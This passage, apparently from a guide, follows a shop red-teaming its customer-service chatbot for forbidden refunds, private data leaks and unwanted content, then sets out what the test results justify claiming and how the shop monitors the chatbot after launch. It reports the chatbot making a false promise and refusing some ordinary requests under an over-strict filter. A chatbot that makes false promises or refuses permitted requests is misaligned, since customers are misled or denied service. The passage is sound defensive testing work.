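The second tester spends ten hours trying to get a forbidden refund and ten hours trying to get private data, and gets neither. He gets another false promise after three and a half hours. This passes the rule, and staff would notice the price before accepting the order. But the chatbot now refuses 12 of the 200 ordinary requests because the new filter is too strict. The shop loosens the filter and reruns the whole static suite, and the tester repeats his two hours on insults, dangerous advice and unrelated work. This time the chatbot refuses four ordinary requests, two of the 100 prompts for unwanted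 content succeed, and nobody gets dangerous advice. The shop releases this version.

| Evidence for the released version | What the shop may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| None of 100 refund prompts worked | These prompts failed; by the rule of three, at most about 3% of similar ones would work | That other approaches will fail |
| No forbidden refund in 10 hours | A tester who knew the design failed; such a tester would probably need more than about 3 hours on average | That the chatbot can't be tricked |
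| A false promise after 3.5 hours | The weakness takes some skill to find, and staff check unusual prices | That the chatbot never makes false promises |
| 4 of 200 ordinary requests refused | About 2% of similar requests fail, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 5% | That customers won't notice |
| Daily limit of £1,000 | Chatbot refunds can't cost more than £1,000 a day if the payment software works | That every refund is correct |

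The claim about the daily limit is the most useful to the shop's owner because it holds however skilled the attacker is. The three-hour estimate applies the rule of three to a single tester's hours, so it would be unwise to advertise it.

After launch, a staff member checks every chatbot refund the next morning, and an alert goes off if refunds or traffic reach twice their usual level. Staff also read 200 random conversations a month. If they find nothing wrong, up to 1.5% of conversations could still contain a problem, which is 300 out of 20,000. Reading a sample can therefore catch common failures, but the refund records and alerts are more likely to reveal rare and expensive ones.

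The shop practises turning off the chatbot's ability to issue refunds, so that whoever is on duty can do it within 15 minutes. When somebody finds a new trick, the shop saves the conversation, has a language model write variations and fixes the cause. It adds some of the variations to the static suite and keeps the rest to check the fix. It reruns the suite after every change, including when the supplier updates the underlying model. It hires an adaptive tester again before giving the chatbot a new power, such as changing delivery addresses.
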